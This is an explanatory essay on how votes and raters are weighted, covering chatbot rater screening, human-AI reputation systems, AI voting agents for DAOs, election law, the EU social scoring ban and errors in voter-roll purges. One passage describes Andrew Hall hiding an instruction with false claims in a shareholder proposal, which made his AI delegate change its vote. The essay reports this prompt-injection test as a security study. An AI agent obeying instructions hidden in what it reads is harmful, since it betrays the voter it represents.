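Paid raters have a more direct effect on chatbots than most of these consultations do. They pick the better of two answers, and developers use their choices to train a reward model, a program that predicts which answers people will prefer. The reward model guides the chatbot's training. Since some raters click at random, companies often check raters' choices against reference answers or other raters' choices. They may dismiss raters who score badly or give their choices less weight.

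Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described such a gate in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, OpenAI's paper on a forerunner of ChatGPT. Candidates labelled sensitive text and ranked answers. The researchers compared the results with their own, using 75% agreement as a rough cut-off, and hired about 40 contractors. Even after this screening, the contractors agreed with one another on only about 73% of comparisons.

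Checking against reference answers works well when a question has a correct answer, such as a sum, but is less reliable for matters of taste. Suppose ten raters each compare 100 pairs of answers. They have the same taste on 80 pairs, but the other 20 involve jokes about religion, where seven raters prefer the joke and three prefer a serious answer. In 5% of comparisons, each rater mistakenly picks the answer they like less. The company's reference answers reflect the taste of the seven.

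| Rater | Matches on 80 shared questions | Matches on 20 contested questions | Agreement score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of the seven | 76 | 19 | 95% |
| One of the three | 76 | 1 | 77% |
| A careless rater, for comparison | 62 | 15 | 77% |

The careless rater makes mistakes on every topic, while each of the three has a consistent view on one topic, but they all get the same score. A cutoff of 80% would dismiss all of them. The company could instead weight raters by the formula from the epistocracy debate, ln(p / (1 − p)), using the agreement score for p. This would halve the three raters' influence.

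The effect on training can be larger than these weights suggest. A common type of reward model, based on the same Bradley-Terry model that Tournesol adapts, learns a score gap between two answers equal to the logarithm of the odds that people prefer the first. On the contested questions, it would learn:

| Treatment of raters | Influence of the three | Choices favouring the joke | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
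| Everyone counts equally | 30% | 68% | 0.75 |
| Weights from the formula | 15% | 82% | 1.49 |
| Gate at 80% | 0% | 95% | 2.94 |

The joke wins even when everyone counts equally, as under majority rule. But the gate makes the preference for it look about four times as strong and removes nearly all evidence of objections. The developer may then see no reason to let users choose or to make the chatbot more careful with religious jokes.

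The company could avoid this mistake by also comparing the raters with each other. Two of the three dissenters would agree on about 90% of the contested questions, while two careless raters would agree on about 65%. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged a related problem with their own small group of contractors and suggested that a minority group's preferences might deserve more weight when a text particularly affects that group.

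Some methods keep raters' disagreements in the data. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Lam and colleagues, 2022) trains a model to predict each rater's individual judgment, then lets whoever runs the system choose the mix of people in a simulated jury. When online community moderators chose their own juries for judging toxic comments, the verdict changed in 14% of cases. That figure measures how often the choice of raters matters, not which verdicts were better. The method makes the decision about weights visible, but somebody still has to make it by choosing the jury.

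Keeping every rater may not be enough if all the answers they compare are alike. In *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), Zhang, Milli and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that their preferences varied much more than the answers of 21 language models. A rater who wants an answer that none of the models offers can't express that by choosing between two similar ones. The researchers therefore collected almost 200,000 comparisons using answers deliberately made more varied. This gives raters back some choice, much as open nominations give voters a better choice of candidates.

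### Reputation for people and AI systems together

In all these schemes, people judge AI. In *A Liquid Democracy System for Human-Computer Societies*, Kolonin, Goertzel and colleagues (2022) instead propose that people and AI systems rate each other, and that each member's governing power depend on the resulting reputation. They worry that if power came from computing capacity or money, a hostile AI system, or a few people controlling one, could take over a mixed community.

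The paper's algorithm extends PageRank by giving recent ratings more weight than old ones. All ratings are public so that members can check for cheating. Human ratings have "unconditional precedence" over those from AI systems, but the paper gives no formula for this. The rule would also require knowing which accounts belong to humans, and Idena's operators got hundreds of accounts past such a check by paying real people.

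The tests had nothing to do with government. Kolonin and colleagues compared computed reputations with lists of trusted and untrusted accounts on Steemit, a social network. They also simulated a marketplace in which 5% of buyers and sellers were dishonest and regularly switched to new accounts. These are the shares of honest buyers' spending that went to scammers in a six-month simulation with 1,000 participants:

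| Reputation system | New accounts every 182 days | New accounts every 10 days |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 4.4% |
| Version of PageRank | 2.7% | 4.7% |
| Ratings weighted by size of purchase | 2.3% | 3.0% |
| The same, plus the rater's time in the market | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| The same as the third row, plus the rater's total spending | 2.2% | 0.3% |

Ordinary PageRank made fraud slightly worse. Counting a rater's time in the market almost eliminated fraud when scammers changed accounts every ten days, but was much less effective against those who kept accounts longer. AI agents can easily wait for months, so time is a weak defence against them. Counting time also favours early members. Counting total spending gives wealthy raters more influence, the kind of power Kolonin and colleagues wanted to replace.

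Znidar and Kolonin (2026), in *Extending Liquid Rank Toward Multi-Source Reputation Aggregation*, add scores from outside the community, such as the result of an identity check. In their example, the calculation is:

reputation = 0.8 × reputation earned inside + 0.2 × outside score

Every account starts at 0.5 on both scores. One that passes an identity check gets an outside score of 1, which raises its reputation to 0.6 even if its owner has contributed nothing. The starting value matters more than this increase, because if power were proportional to reputation, 100 idle accounts at 0.5 would together have as much power as 50 members with perfect scores. A lower starting value would give idle accounts less power, but it would also leave honest newcomers with little say.

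The software for the basic algorithm exists, but the mixed society of people and AI systems is still a proposal. Znidar and Kolonin tried their extension only on an invented example and say it needs to be tested in simulations, including simulations of deliberate manipulation, before anyone deploys it.

### Buterin's personal voting agents

Vitalik Buterin would rather have AI vote on behalf of people than hold power of its own. In January 2026 he called for new kinds of DAO because he considered token voting inefficient and easy to capture (The Block, *Vitalik Buterin calls for 'different and better' DAOs beyond token-holder voting*, 2026). The following month he proposed a remedy for low turnout. He wrote that DAOs face thousands of decisions in many fields, and that "most people don't have the time or skill" to be experts in even one field. Delegating to another person concentrates power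 and leaves the voter with no say afterwards.

Vitalik Buterin has proposed giving each DAO member a personal AI agent that learns from their messages and stated values. The agent would vote on routine matters and refer important ones to its owner (Rodrigues, 2026, *Ethereum's Vitalik Buterin proposes AI 'stewards' to help reinvent DAO governance*). Zero-knowledge proofs would show that the owner was eligible without revealing their identity or vote, which would make bribery and coercion harder. Agents could also bet on whether proposals would pass, to help filter out the bad ones.

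Buterin presents this as an alternative to handing government to AI. Traders Union's *Vitalik Buterin outlines AI vision for decentralized governance* quotes him warning that government by AI would produce poor work while AI is weak and be "doom-maximizing" once it is strong. In a later essay, *AI With Us, Not Without Us* (2026), he imagines a copy of the agent entering a sealed computing environment, reading an organisation's confidential information and revealing only its decision. A large group could then decide matters that members usually can't discuss in public, such as job applications.

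The agents could make DAOs harder to take over. In the earlier example of a DAO with a million tokens at $10 each, an attacker needed about $500,000 to outvote the holders of 50,000 tokens. If agents raised turnout to 400,000 tokens, the attacker would need about $4 million. But the agents wouldn't make votes more equal, because large holders would keep their extra weight.

The protection also depends on the agents deciding independently. In the same essay, Buterin complains that the world has perhaps twenty AI models "that really are more like three". If ten thousand agents' errors had a correlation of 0.2, they would be equivalent to about five independent agents under the formula for correlated experts. A flaw in one popular model could swing the vote even if turnout were very high.

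One critic opposes any voting by machines. *Vitalik Buterin proposes that AI votes for us*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, accepts that DAOs have a turnout problem but argues that people should cast their own votes in secret. It promotes BeTrueCore, an unbuilt system that would weight votes by "the quality of ethical judgments verified over time". Somebody would have to define a good ethical judgment, and members who disagreed with the definition would lose voting weight. BeTrueCore would also have people make seven decisions a day, taking up to two hours, which makes it a poor solution for voters who are short of time.

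### How well AI delegates represent people

Andrew Hall, a political scientist at Stanford who also consults for a16z crypto and Meta, tested a similar idea on shareholder votes. In *I Built Myself an AI Delegate—And Then I Broke It*, he describes teaching an agent his views on how companies should be run. It voted as he would have on a difficult proposal about Microsoft. He then hid an instruction in the proposal's text, with false claims about which investors supported it, and the agent changed its vote. Hall concluded that AI should advise voters but not vote unsupervised.

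A person can fall for false claims too, but if thousands of voters use the same model, one well-crafted proposal could mislead all their agents at once. Hall expects proposal writers to start testing their proposals on the main models before publishing them. He suggests offering voters a range of models with different outlooks, which would also reduce the correlation that worries Buterin.

Hall, Piper Fleming and Madeleine Mayhew then had a class of thirty students train their own agents, an exercise they describe in *Training AI to Govern for Us*. The students had already voted on ten shareholder proposals without knowing that these votes would be used to test the agents. On average, the agents matched 62% of their students' votes, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Even this small advantage may be overstated, because an agent that always gave its student's more common answer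 would have matched about 62% even if the student had tossed a coin for every vote.

Two agents matched all ten of their students' votes. Those students had pushed them to ask harder questions or argue with the answers, so better training may help. The class also used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and stronger models may do better. But some students weren't sure what they thought about an issue until the AI suggested a principle, and in those cases it's hard to say whose opinion the agent represented.

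The agents did worse when they had to bargain. In a mock legislature, each agent had 100 tokens to trade for votes on three divisive proposals, and the students couldn't intervene. One agent sensibly sold its vote on an issue its student cared little about and spent the proceeds on others. Another voted against all its student's preferences. Many bought votes from agents that already agreed with them. To bargain well, the agents needed to know which issues mattered most to their students, as well as how the students would vote on each proposal.

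Studies of AI voting in DAOs often take the easier approach of measuring how closely an AI agrees with human decisions. *DAO-AI* (2025) compares an AI system's decisions with those of token holders on 3,383 proposals from eight DAOs, counting the holders' votes both by tokens and by number of voters. *QOC DAO* (2025), which proposes moving DAO decisions from people to AI in stages, cites a case study in which an AI's recommendations matched 97% of past decisions. If nearly all the past proposals had passed, an agent that approved everything would have matched about as many. Scoring an agent by its agreement with a token-weighted majority also rewards it for siding with the largest holders, whose power Buterin wanted to reduce.

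Some AI delegates already exist outside the classroom. According to Hall, JPMorgan is reportedly replacing human advisers with an AI system for voting the shares in $7 trillion of client assets. Blockful's *Exploring AI Potential in DAO Governance* describes agents that read DAO proposals and vote automatically. Each agent has a declared bias, such as favouring public goods at ENS, and people can choose one or write instructions for a new one. Blockful's system is simpler than Buterin's plan because the agents run on the company's servers, so voters have to trust it not to change the instructions.

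## What election law and the EU ban on social scoring allow

A private group such as a DAO can weight its votes by reputation, or hand them to AI agents, because few laws govern how it counts them. Governments have much less freedom, because human rights law requires equal votes in public elections. Since February 2025, the EU has also banned some uses of AI to score people, by companies as well as public bodies.

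### Equal votes in public elections

More than 170 countries have joined the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. Article 25 gives every citizen the right, without unreasonable restrictions, to vote and stand in elections held by "universal and equal suffrage" (Australian Human Rights Commission, *Right to take part in public affairs, voting rights*).

The UN Human Rights Committee's *General Comment 25* (1996) says that the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights requires one person, one vote, and that each elector's vote should equal any other's. That rules out Mill's extra votes for graduates. The committee also considers literacy, educational and property requirements unreasonable, so most versions of Brennan's restricted suffrage would fail. Limits on who can stand for election must be based on objective and reasonable criteria. The committee's comments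 are authoritative but not strictly binding on governments. China, which keeps people who have defaulted on court judgments off some candidate lists, has signed the covenant but never ratified it.

The US Supreme Court arrived at a similar rule in the 1960s. In *Gray v. Sanders* (1963), it struck down a Georgia system that gave rural counties extra weight in statewide primaries. It held that everyone who takes part in an election must have an equal vote, whatever their race, sex, occupation or income. That ruled out occupation, the test Mill had suggested. *Reynolds v. Sims* (1964) extended the principle to state legislatures. Alabama's largest Senate district had about 41 times as many people as its smallest, so a vote in the smallest counted about 41 times as much.

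*Kramer v. Union Free School District* (1969) comes closer to the argument about competence. New York let only parents and people who owned or rented taxable property vote in some school elections. Officials argued that school policy had become so complicated that only people interested enough to inform themselves should vote. The Court rejected the rule as too crude, because it excluded an interested taxpayer who lived with his parents and admitted tenants who might not care about schools. It didn't decide whether a state may ever limit the vote to interested people. A state that used a trust score would have to show that the score picked out the right voters much more precisely.

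Congress has permanently banned literacy tests for voting. The same ban bars states from requiring voters to show knowledge of a particular subject, possess "good moral character", or get registered voters to vouch for their qualifications. It therefore covers a knowledge quiz, a character score or a trust graph used to decide who can vote.

The equal-vote rule has a narrow exception. In *Salyer Land Co. v. Tulare Lake Basin Water Storage District* (1973), the Court let a California water district give votes only to landowners, in proportion to the value of their land, because the district had a limited purpose and its work mostly affected them. Allocating votes by trustworthiness score might be legal in a similarly specialised body, but a city council probably wouldn't qualify.

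### Exclusions that remain lawful

Equal suffrage allows countries to exclude some people from voting. They can set a minimum age and reserve national elections for citizens. The UN Human Rights Committee also accepts established mental incapacity as a possible ground for exclusion. It allows countries to suspend a person's right to vote after a criminal conviction, for a period proportionate to the offence and the sentence.

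Courts disagree about when a state may deny people the vote because of a criminal conviction. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2005 that Britain's blanket ban on voting by convicted prisoners was too broad. Since 1974, the US Supreme Court has allowed states to deny the vote even to people who have completed their sentences.

A birth certificate can settle a dispute about age, and citizenship papers can usually settle one about nationality. Disqualifying someone for a conviction is closer to judging their character, but a prosecutor has to prove a particular offence, the defendant can answer the charge, and the law sets the consequence in advance. A computed character score would combine many acts, most of them legal, and a person's score could fall below the threshold without anyone deciding that they had done something serious enough to lose a vote. Such a score would be difficult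 to defend as an "objective and reasonable" ground, which the committee requires.

### What the EU bans

Article 5(1)(c) of the EU's AI Act, often described as a ban on social scoring, bans only scoring that meets several conditions at once. The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* (February 2025) explains these conditions. The guidelines are non-binding, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU Commission Issues Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Under EU AI Act* (2025) notes, and courts could read the law differently.

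| Condition | What meets it | What probably doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody sells, supplies or uses an AI system | Software that infers from data how to produce a score | Software that only applies rules written entirely by people |
| It evaluates or classifies people | A number, ranking or label for individuals or groups | A rating of a company that doesn't depend on the behaviour of its staff |
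| It does so over a certain period | Records of conduct that build up over time | A one-off grade from a single, specific setting |
| It uses social behaviour or personal characteristics | Volunteering, paying debts, obeying traffic rules, health, reliability | Very little, because both terms are broad |
| The score leads to worse treatment | A decision in which the score plays a sufficiently important part | A decision in which the score hardly matters |

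The ban can apply even if the score is only one cause of the decision. A council can't avoid it by having an official approve whatever the software recommends, or by buying the score from another organisation. The treatment only has to leave the person worse off than others, even if it causes no measurable damage. Rewards can count too, because a benefit for people with high scores may leave everyone else worse off.

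Even then, the ban applies only if the treatment is unfair in at least one of two ways. It may penalise somebody in one part of life using data from an unrelated part, as when a tax authority picks people for inspection partly because of their social habits. Or it may be unjustified or out of proportion to what the person did.

The European Commission illustrates disproportionate treatment with a hypothetical municipality that scores its residents' trustworthiness, withdraws benefits from those with low scores and monitors them more closely. Their offences include volunteering too little, returning library books late and leaving rubbish out on the wrong day. This example closely resembles the points scheme in the Chinese city of Meritown.

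Meritown's scheme might nevertheless escape the ban if an EU city copied it. The AI Act's preamble excludes systems that automatically carry out rules defined only by people. Meritown's points came from a written rulebook, and a program that adds them up doesn't infer anything. A model that predicted trustworthiness from the same records would bring the scheme within the Act's definition of AI. The distinction makes sense in a law about AI, but it leaves out much of what people usually call social scoring. Residents would have to rely on privacy, equality and constitutional law instead.

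Scoring people for a specific purpose remains legal if the data is relevant and the consequences are proportionate. A lender can score an applicant on income and debts, and an insurer can charge a driver more for speeding. If a regulator investigates, the organisations that supply and use the system must show that their data and penalties are justified.

Companies that break the ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the limit is the lower of the two. National law determines whether and how much authorities can fine public bodies, so the city in the Commission's example might pay nothing in one country and a large sum in another. These penalties have been available only since August 2025, and it's unclear how strictly national authorities will apply them to voting or community governance.

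### Automated decisions and the right to an explanation

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, covers automated decisions whether or not the software counts as AI. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision made solely by automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, that a law authorises with suitable safeguards, or to which the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can give their side, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene.

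In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score. A lender had turned down somebody with a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit-rating company, which argued that it only calculated scores and didn't make decisions. If the court had accepted that argument, the applicant could have been stuck between a lender that didn't know how the score worked and a scoring company that refused to explain it.

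If a city bought residents' trust scores from a contractor and excluded everyone below 60, the ruling would prevent the contractor from avoiding Article 22 by pointing out that the city had chosen the threshold. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* discusses how data protection authorities' guidance on meaningful human intervention could be relevant to AI scores under both laws. If an official looks at the evidence and can overrule the score, the decision may fall outside Article 22. It may still fall under the AI Act, which also covers decisions that combine a score with human judgment.

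The Court of Justice clarified what an explanation must contain in February 2025, in a case involving the credit-rating company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused someone a contract costing €10 a month. The court held that the person was entitled to a clear account of how the system had used their data, and that a complicated formula wouldn't be enough. Explaining how different data would have changed the result might be acceptable. A resident could then learn, for example, that they would have been allowed to vote if they hadn't paid their taxes late twice. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, a regulator or court can examine the details and decide what to disclose.

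The AI Act also grants a right to an explanation, but only for decisions based on certain high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or in awarding public benefits. It doesn't clearly cover a vote on a local budget, so the GDPR is probably the safer basis for a claim.

### A city, a platform and a DAO

Participatory budgeting lets residents vote on how to spend part of a city's budget. Suppose a city in the EU limits the vote to residents whose civic score is above 60, and an AI model calculates the score from volunteering, parking fines, library records and late taxes. This rule would almost certainly break the EU ban on social scoring, because most of the data has nothing to do with judging proposals for a playground or a bus shelter, and losing a vote is a disproportionate penalty for something as minor as an overdue library book. Giving high scorers a second vote instead would have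 the same problem, because everyone else would lose influence.

The city would be in a stronger position if it excluded only people who had cheated in an earlier budget vote, perhaps for one year, because the exclusion would use data from the same activity and respond to serious misconduct. A hand-written points table might fall outside the AI Act, but Article 22 of the GDPR could still apply to a fully automatic refusal. The UN Human Rights Committee's guidance also forbids unreasonable restrictions on direct participation, including in popular assemblies with power over local issues. It is less clear whether that covers a purely advisory budget vote.

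A platform that weights raters is more likely to comply with the ban. Community Notes probably meets several of the conditions for the ban to apply, because it learns its model from data and evaluates people on their behaviour over time. But it uses people's ratings of notes only to decide how much weight to give their other ratings, which is the same context, and a volunteer whose ratings stop counting suffers little harm. The European Commission says that simple averages of user reviews don't necessarily involve AI, but X couldn't safely rely on that because Community Notes does far more than average ratings.

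The answer could change if X lowered a rater's weight because of their purchases, friendships or political posts. It could also change for paid raters who train chatbots, because they may lose their income when an automatic check rejects them. That affects someone much more than losing influence over a note, so Article 22 is more likely to apply. If it does, the three raters in the earlier example who disagreed about religious jokes would have a chance to explain that they hadn't been careless. They might also have a discrimination claim if the disagreement reflected their religion.

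DAOs are the most uncertain of these cases. Many of their formulas, including Colony's fading reputation, are fixed rules and probably don't count as AI. SourceCred's version of PageRank is harder to classify because people wrote the algorithm, but it derives scores from a large network of interactions. Gitcoin's machine-learned check for fake accounts is clearly closer to the definition of AI. Gitcoin could argue that it only detects fraud, using relevant data, and that discounting a suspicious donor's influence is proportionate. But a genuine donor whose gift no longer attracted matching money would still have been treated worse because of a score.

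The AI Act can apply to an organisation outside the EU if people use its system's output within the EU, but a regulator needs to find someone responsible. The Stellar Development Foundation, which runs a voting system, is identifiable. A responsible party may be harder to find for a DAO with anonymous members, no registered office and code that runs automatically, although the Act's definition of a user includes any "other body" as well as people and companies. The regulator might pursue the developers or whoever operates the website, but the Commission's guidelines do not make clear who would be responsible.

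### What mistakes cost when software checks the roll

Governments already use software to look for people who shouldn't be on the electoral roll. These systems check eligibility, such as whether a voter is a citizen or has registered twice, not character. Their mistakes are easier to measure than those of a trust score, because a passport can prove that the software got someone's citizenship wrong, but no document could prove that a person deserved a particular civic score.

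The Interstate Crosscheck Program compared registrations across a group of American states. In 2012 it searched more than 45 million records for people in different states with the same first name, last name and date of birth. In a country with well over 100 million voters, many different people share all three. Goel, Meredith and colleagues (2020), in *One Person, One Vote*, estimated that 97% of the matching pairs of votes in their national data came from two separate people.

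They also examined 100,140 pairs of registrations that Crosscheck had sent to Iowa before the 2012 election. About 65% lacked part of a social security number in at least one state, which left officials unable to confirm the match. In the other 34,900 pairs, the last four digits could show whether the registrations probably belonged to the same person:

| Registrations that someone used to vote in 2012 | Same four digits | Different digits |
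|---|---|---|
| Both | 7 | 1,476 |
| Only the earlier one | 2,542 | 1,678 |
| Only the later one, or one of unknown date | 9,430 | 2,581 |
| Neither | 14,008 | 3,178 |

Crosscheck recommended cancelling the earlier registration when the digits matched and the middle names were consistent. Cancelling all the earlier registrations in the first column would have stopped at most seven double votes and impeded 2,542 people who voted only once. That is about 363 lawful votes for each double vote, which Goel and colleagues round down to "more than 300". One reason is that when people move away and come back, their old registration may become the active one again but keep its original date.

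An Indiana law required officials to cancel registrations based on a matching name and birth date alone, so it would also have covered the pairs in the second column, where the two registrations belonged to different people. Cancelling the earlier registration in those pairs would have affected another 3,154 lawful votes, bringing the total to about 814 lawful votes for each double vote. In 2019, a federal appeals court upheld an order blocking the law because it let officials remove voters without the notice that federal law requires.

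Some of those voters might have noticed the problem in time to register again, so the ratio measures votes put at risk rather than votes known to be lost. The Iowa data may also not represent the whole country. Goel and colleagues considered rates of double voting five to ten times higher than in their sample. Even at ten times the rate, the rule would impede about 36 lawful votes for each double vote under the recommended matching.

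Some of the seven double votes might not be real either. Goel and colleagues estimated that one vote in 4,000 nationally was a double vote if the records of who had voted contained no mistakes. But clerical errors in 1.3% of records would explain nearly all of these double votes. In one case, a North Carolina politician appeared to have voted in two states because his mother had signed beside his old registration in South Carolina.

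### Citizenship checks through SAVE

The largest recent American effort to check voter lists uses SAVE, a federal system that originally checked immigrants' eligibility for public benefits. The Department of Homeland Security overhauled it in 2025 so that states could upload entire lists and search by Social Security number.

The Department of Justice's *Application to Stay the Order of the United States District Court* (2026) describes how SAVE checks voters' citizenship. A state supplies each voter's name, birth date and identifying number, and SAVE searches social security records for a match. If the matching record doesn't confirm citizenship and SAVE has an immigration number for the person, it can search 16 other federal systems. An analyst then reviews anyone whose citizenship is still unconfirmed. If the analyst can't confirm it either, SAVE prompts the state to ask the person for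 proof or to supply more information.

The government reported that the new version verified more than 65 million voters in 26 states between May 2025 and September 2026 and flagged 28,635 as potential noncitizens, or about one in 2,270. An examination published in December 2026 found that 22% of the people flagged were citizens, according to *After DHS flagged possible noncitizen voters* (News From The States, 2026) and *1 in 5 ‘potential noncitizens’ flagged by DHS database are citizens* (Stella, 2026).

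If the same share applied to the government's total, SAVE would have flagged about 6,300 citizens. That would be only one in every 10,000 voters checked, but more than one in five of those flagged. Some of the other 78% may also have been citizens who hadn't proved their status. SAVE still looks far more accurate than Crosscheck's purge rule, although the figures aren't directly comparable, because a flag isn't a cancelled registration and a registered noncitizen may never have voted.

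Critics had reported problems earlier. In June 2026, Singh's *Watch Out for False Voter Fraud Claims Fueled by SAVE Program* (2026) warned that misuse of the error-prone SAVE tool could disenfranchise Americans. In July, ABC News' *System that DHS is urging states to use to assess voter rolls* (2026) reported that some state officials had found faulty data. Newly naturalised citizens are at particular risk if their social security records still show their old status.

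The League of Women Voters and other groups sued, and a federal judge blocked the expanded citizenship-check system in June 2026. NPR's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026) reports that she found violations of the laws on privacy, social security data and administrative procedure. An appeals panel voted 2–1 to keep the block. A court in Florida had meanwhile ordered the government to restore some features for four states under an earlier settlement, so access varied by state.

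In its appeal to the Supreme Court, the government argued that SAVE "does not disqualify any voter", because the states decide what to do with the results. SCHUFA had made much the same argument about lenders. The district judge had found that states might cancel registrations or demand proof because of gaps in federal records. That risk is realistic if officials rely heavily on the flag.

The Supreme Court revived the system in September while the case continued, with three justices dissenting. Federal law bars states from "systematically" removing voters within 90 days of a federal election, but the majority noted that states can still investigate individuals during that time. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson objected that the majority had ignored the possible harm to recently naturalised citizens. The order was temporary and didn't establish that SAVE was accurate or lawful. Five weeks before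 the November election, the checks hadn't produced any large purges, according to News From The States' *Trump thwarted in hunt for rare noncitizen voters as midterms near* (2026).

### India's disputed deletions

India has revised its voter rolls on a much larger scale. Officials removed 4.7 million names in the state of Bihar between June and September 2025, according to Anand's *Yes SIR, no voters*. Many people on any old roll have died or moved, so the total doesn't show how many eligible voters were removed. India's Supreme Court has upheld the revision, a decision Dasgupta (2026) strongly criticises in *Bihar to Bengal, the great Indian disenfranchisement*.

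The court hasn't approved every method. In West Bengal, the Election Commission flagged voters for a "logical discrepancy", such as an implausible age gap between parent and child. In October 2026, the judges said they had allowed this only temporarily and hadn't yet ruled on its legality (Jain, 2026, *'Logical Discrepancy' Category Allowed In Bengal SIR As Interim Arrangement*). They also asked how the label could apply to someone already on the 2003 roll.

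At the same hearing, the court told the commission to look for roughly 4.3 million missing Delhi voters within two weeks, according to Lakshmi T (2026), in *SC tells EC to find the 43 lakh missing Delhi voters*. Hindustan Times' *Supreme Court questions Election Commission on use of Form 6, ‘logical discrepancy’* (2026) says the judges wanted officials to contact people left off the draft roll. This shifts some of the work from voters to the authority that omitted them, which should help people who don't know they were left off or can't easily gather the paperwork.

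Sibal (2026), in *The missing votes and the politics of electoral deletion*, writes that tribunals have reversed the overwhelming majority of the deletions that people challenged. Sibal is an opposition politician and a prominent lawyer. People who appeal probably have better evidence than those who don't, so the success rate can't be applied to all the deletions. It does suggest that many eligible people were wrongly removed and had to appeal to regain their vote. Anyone who wins an appeal after polling day has still missed that election.
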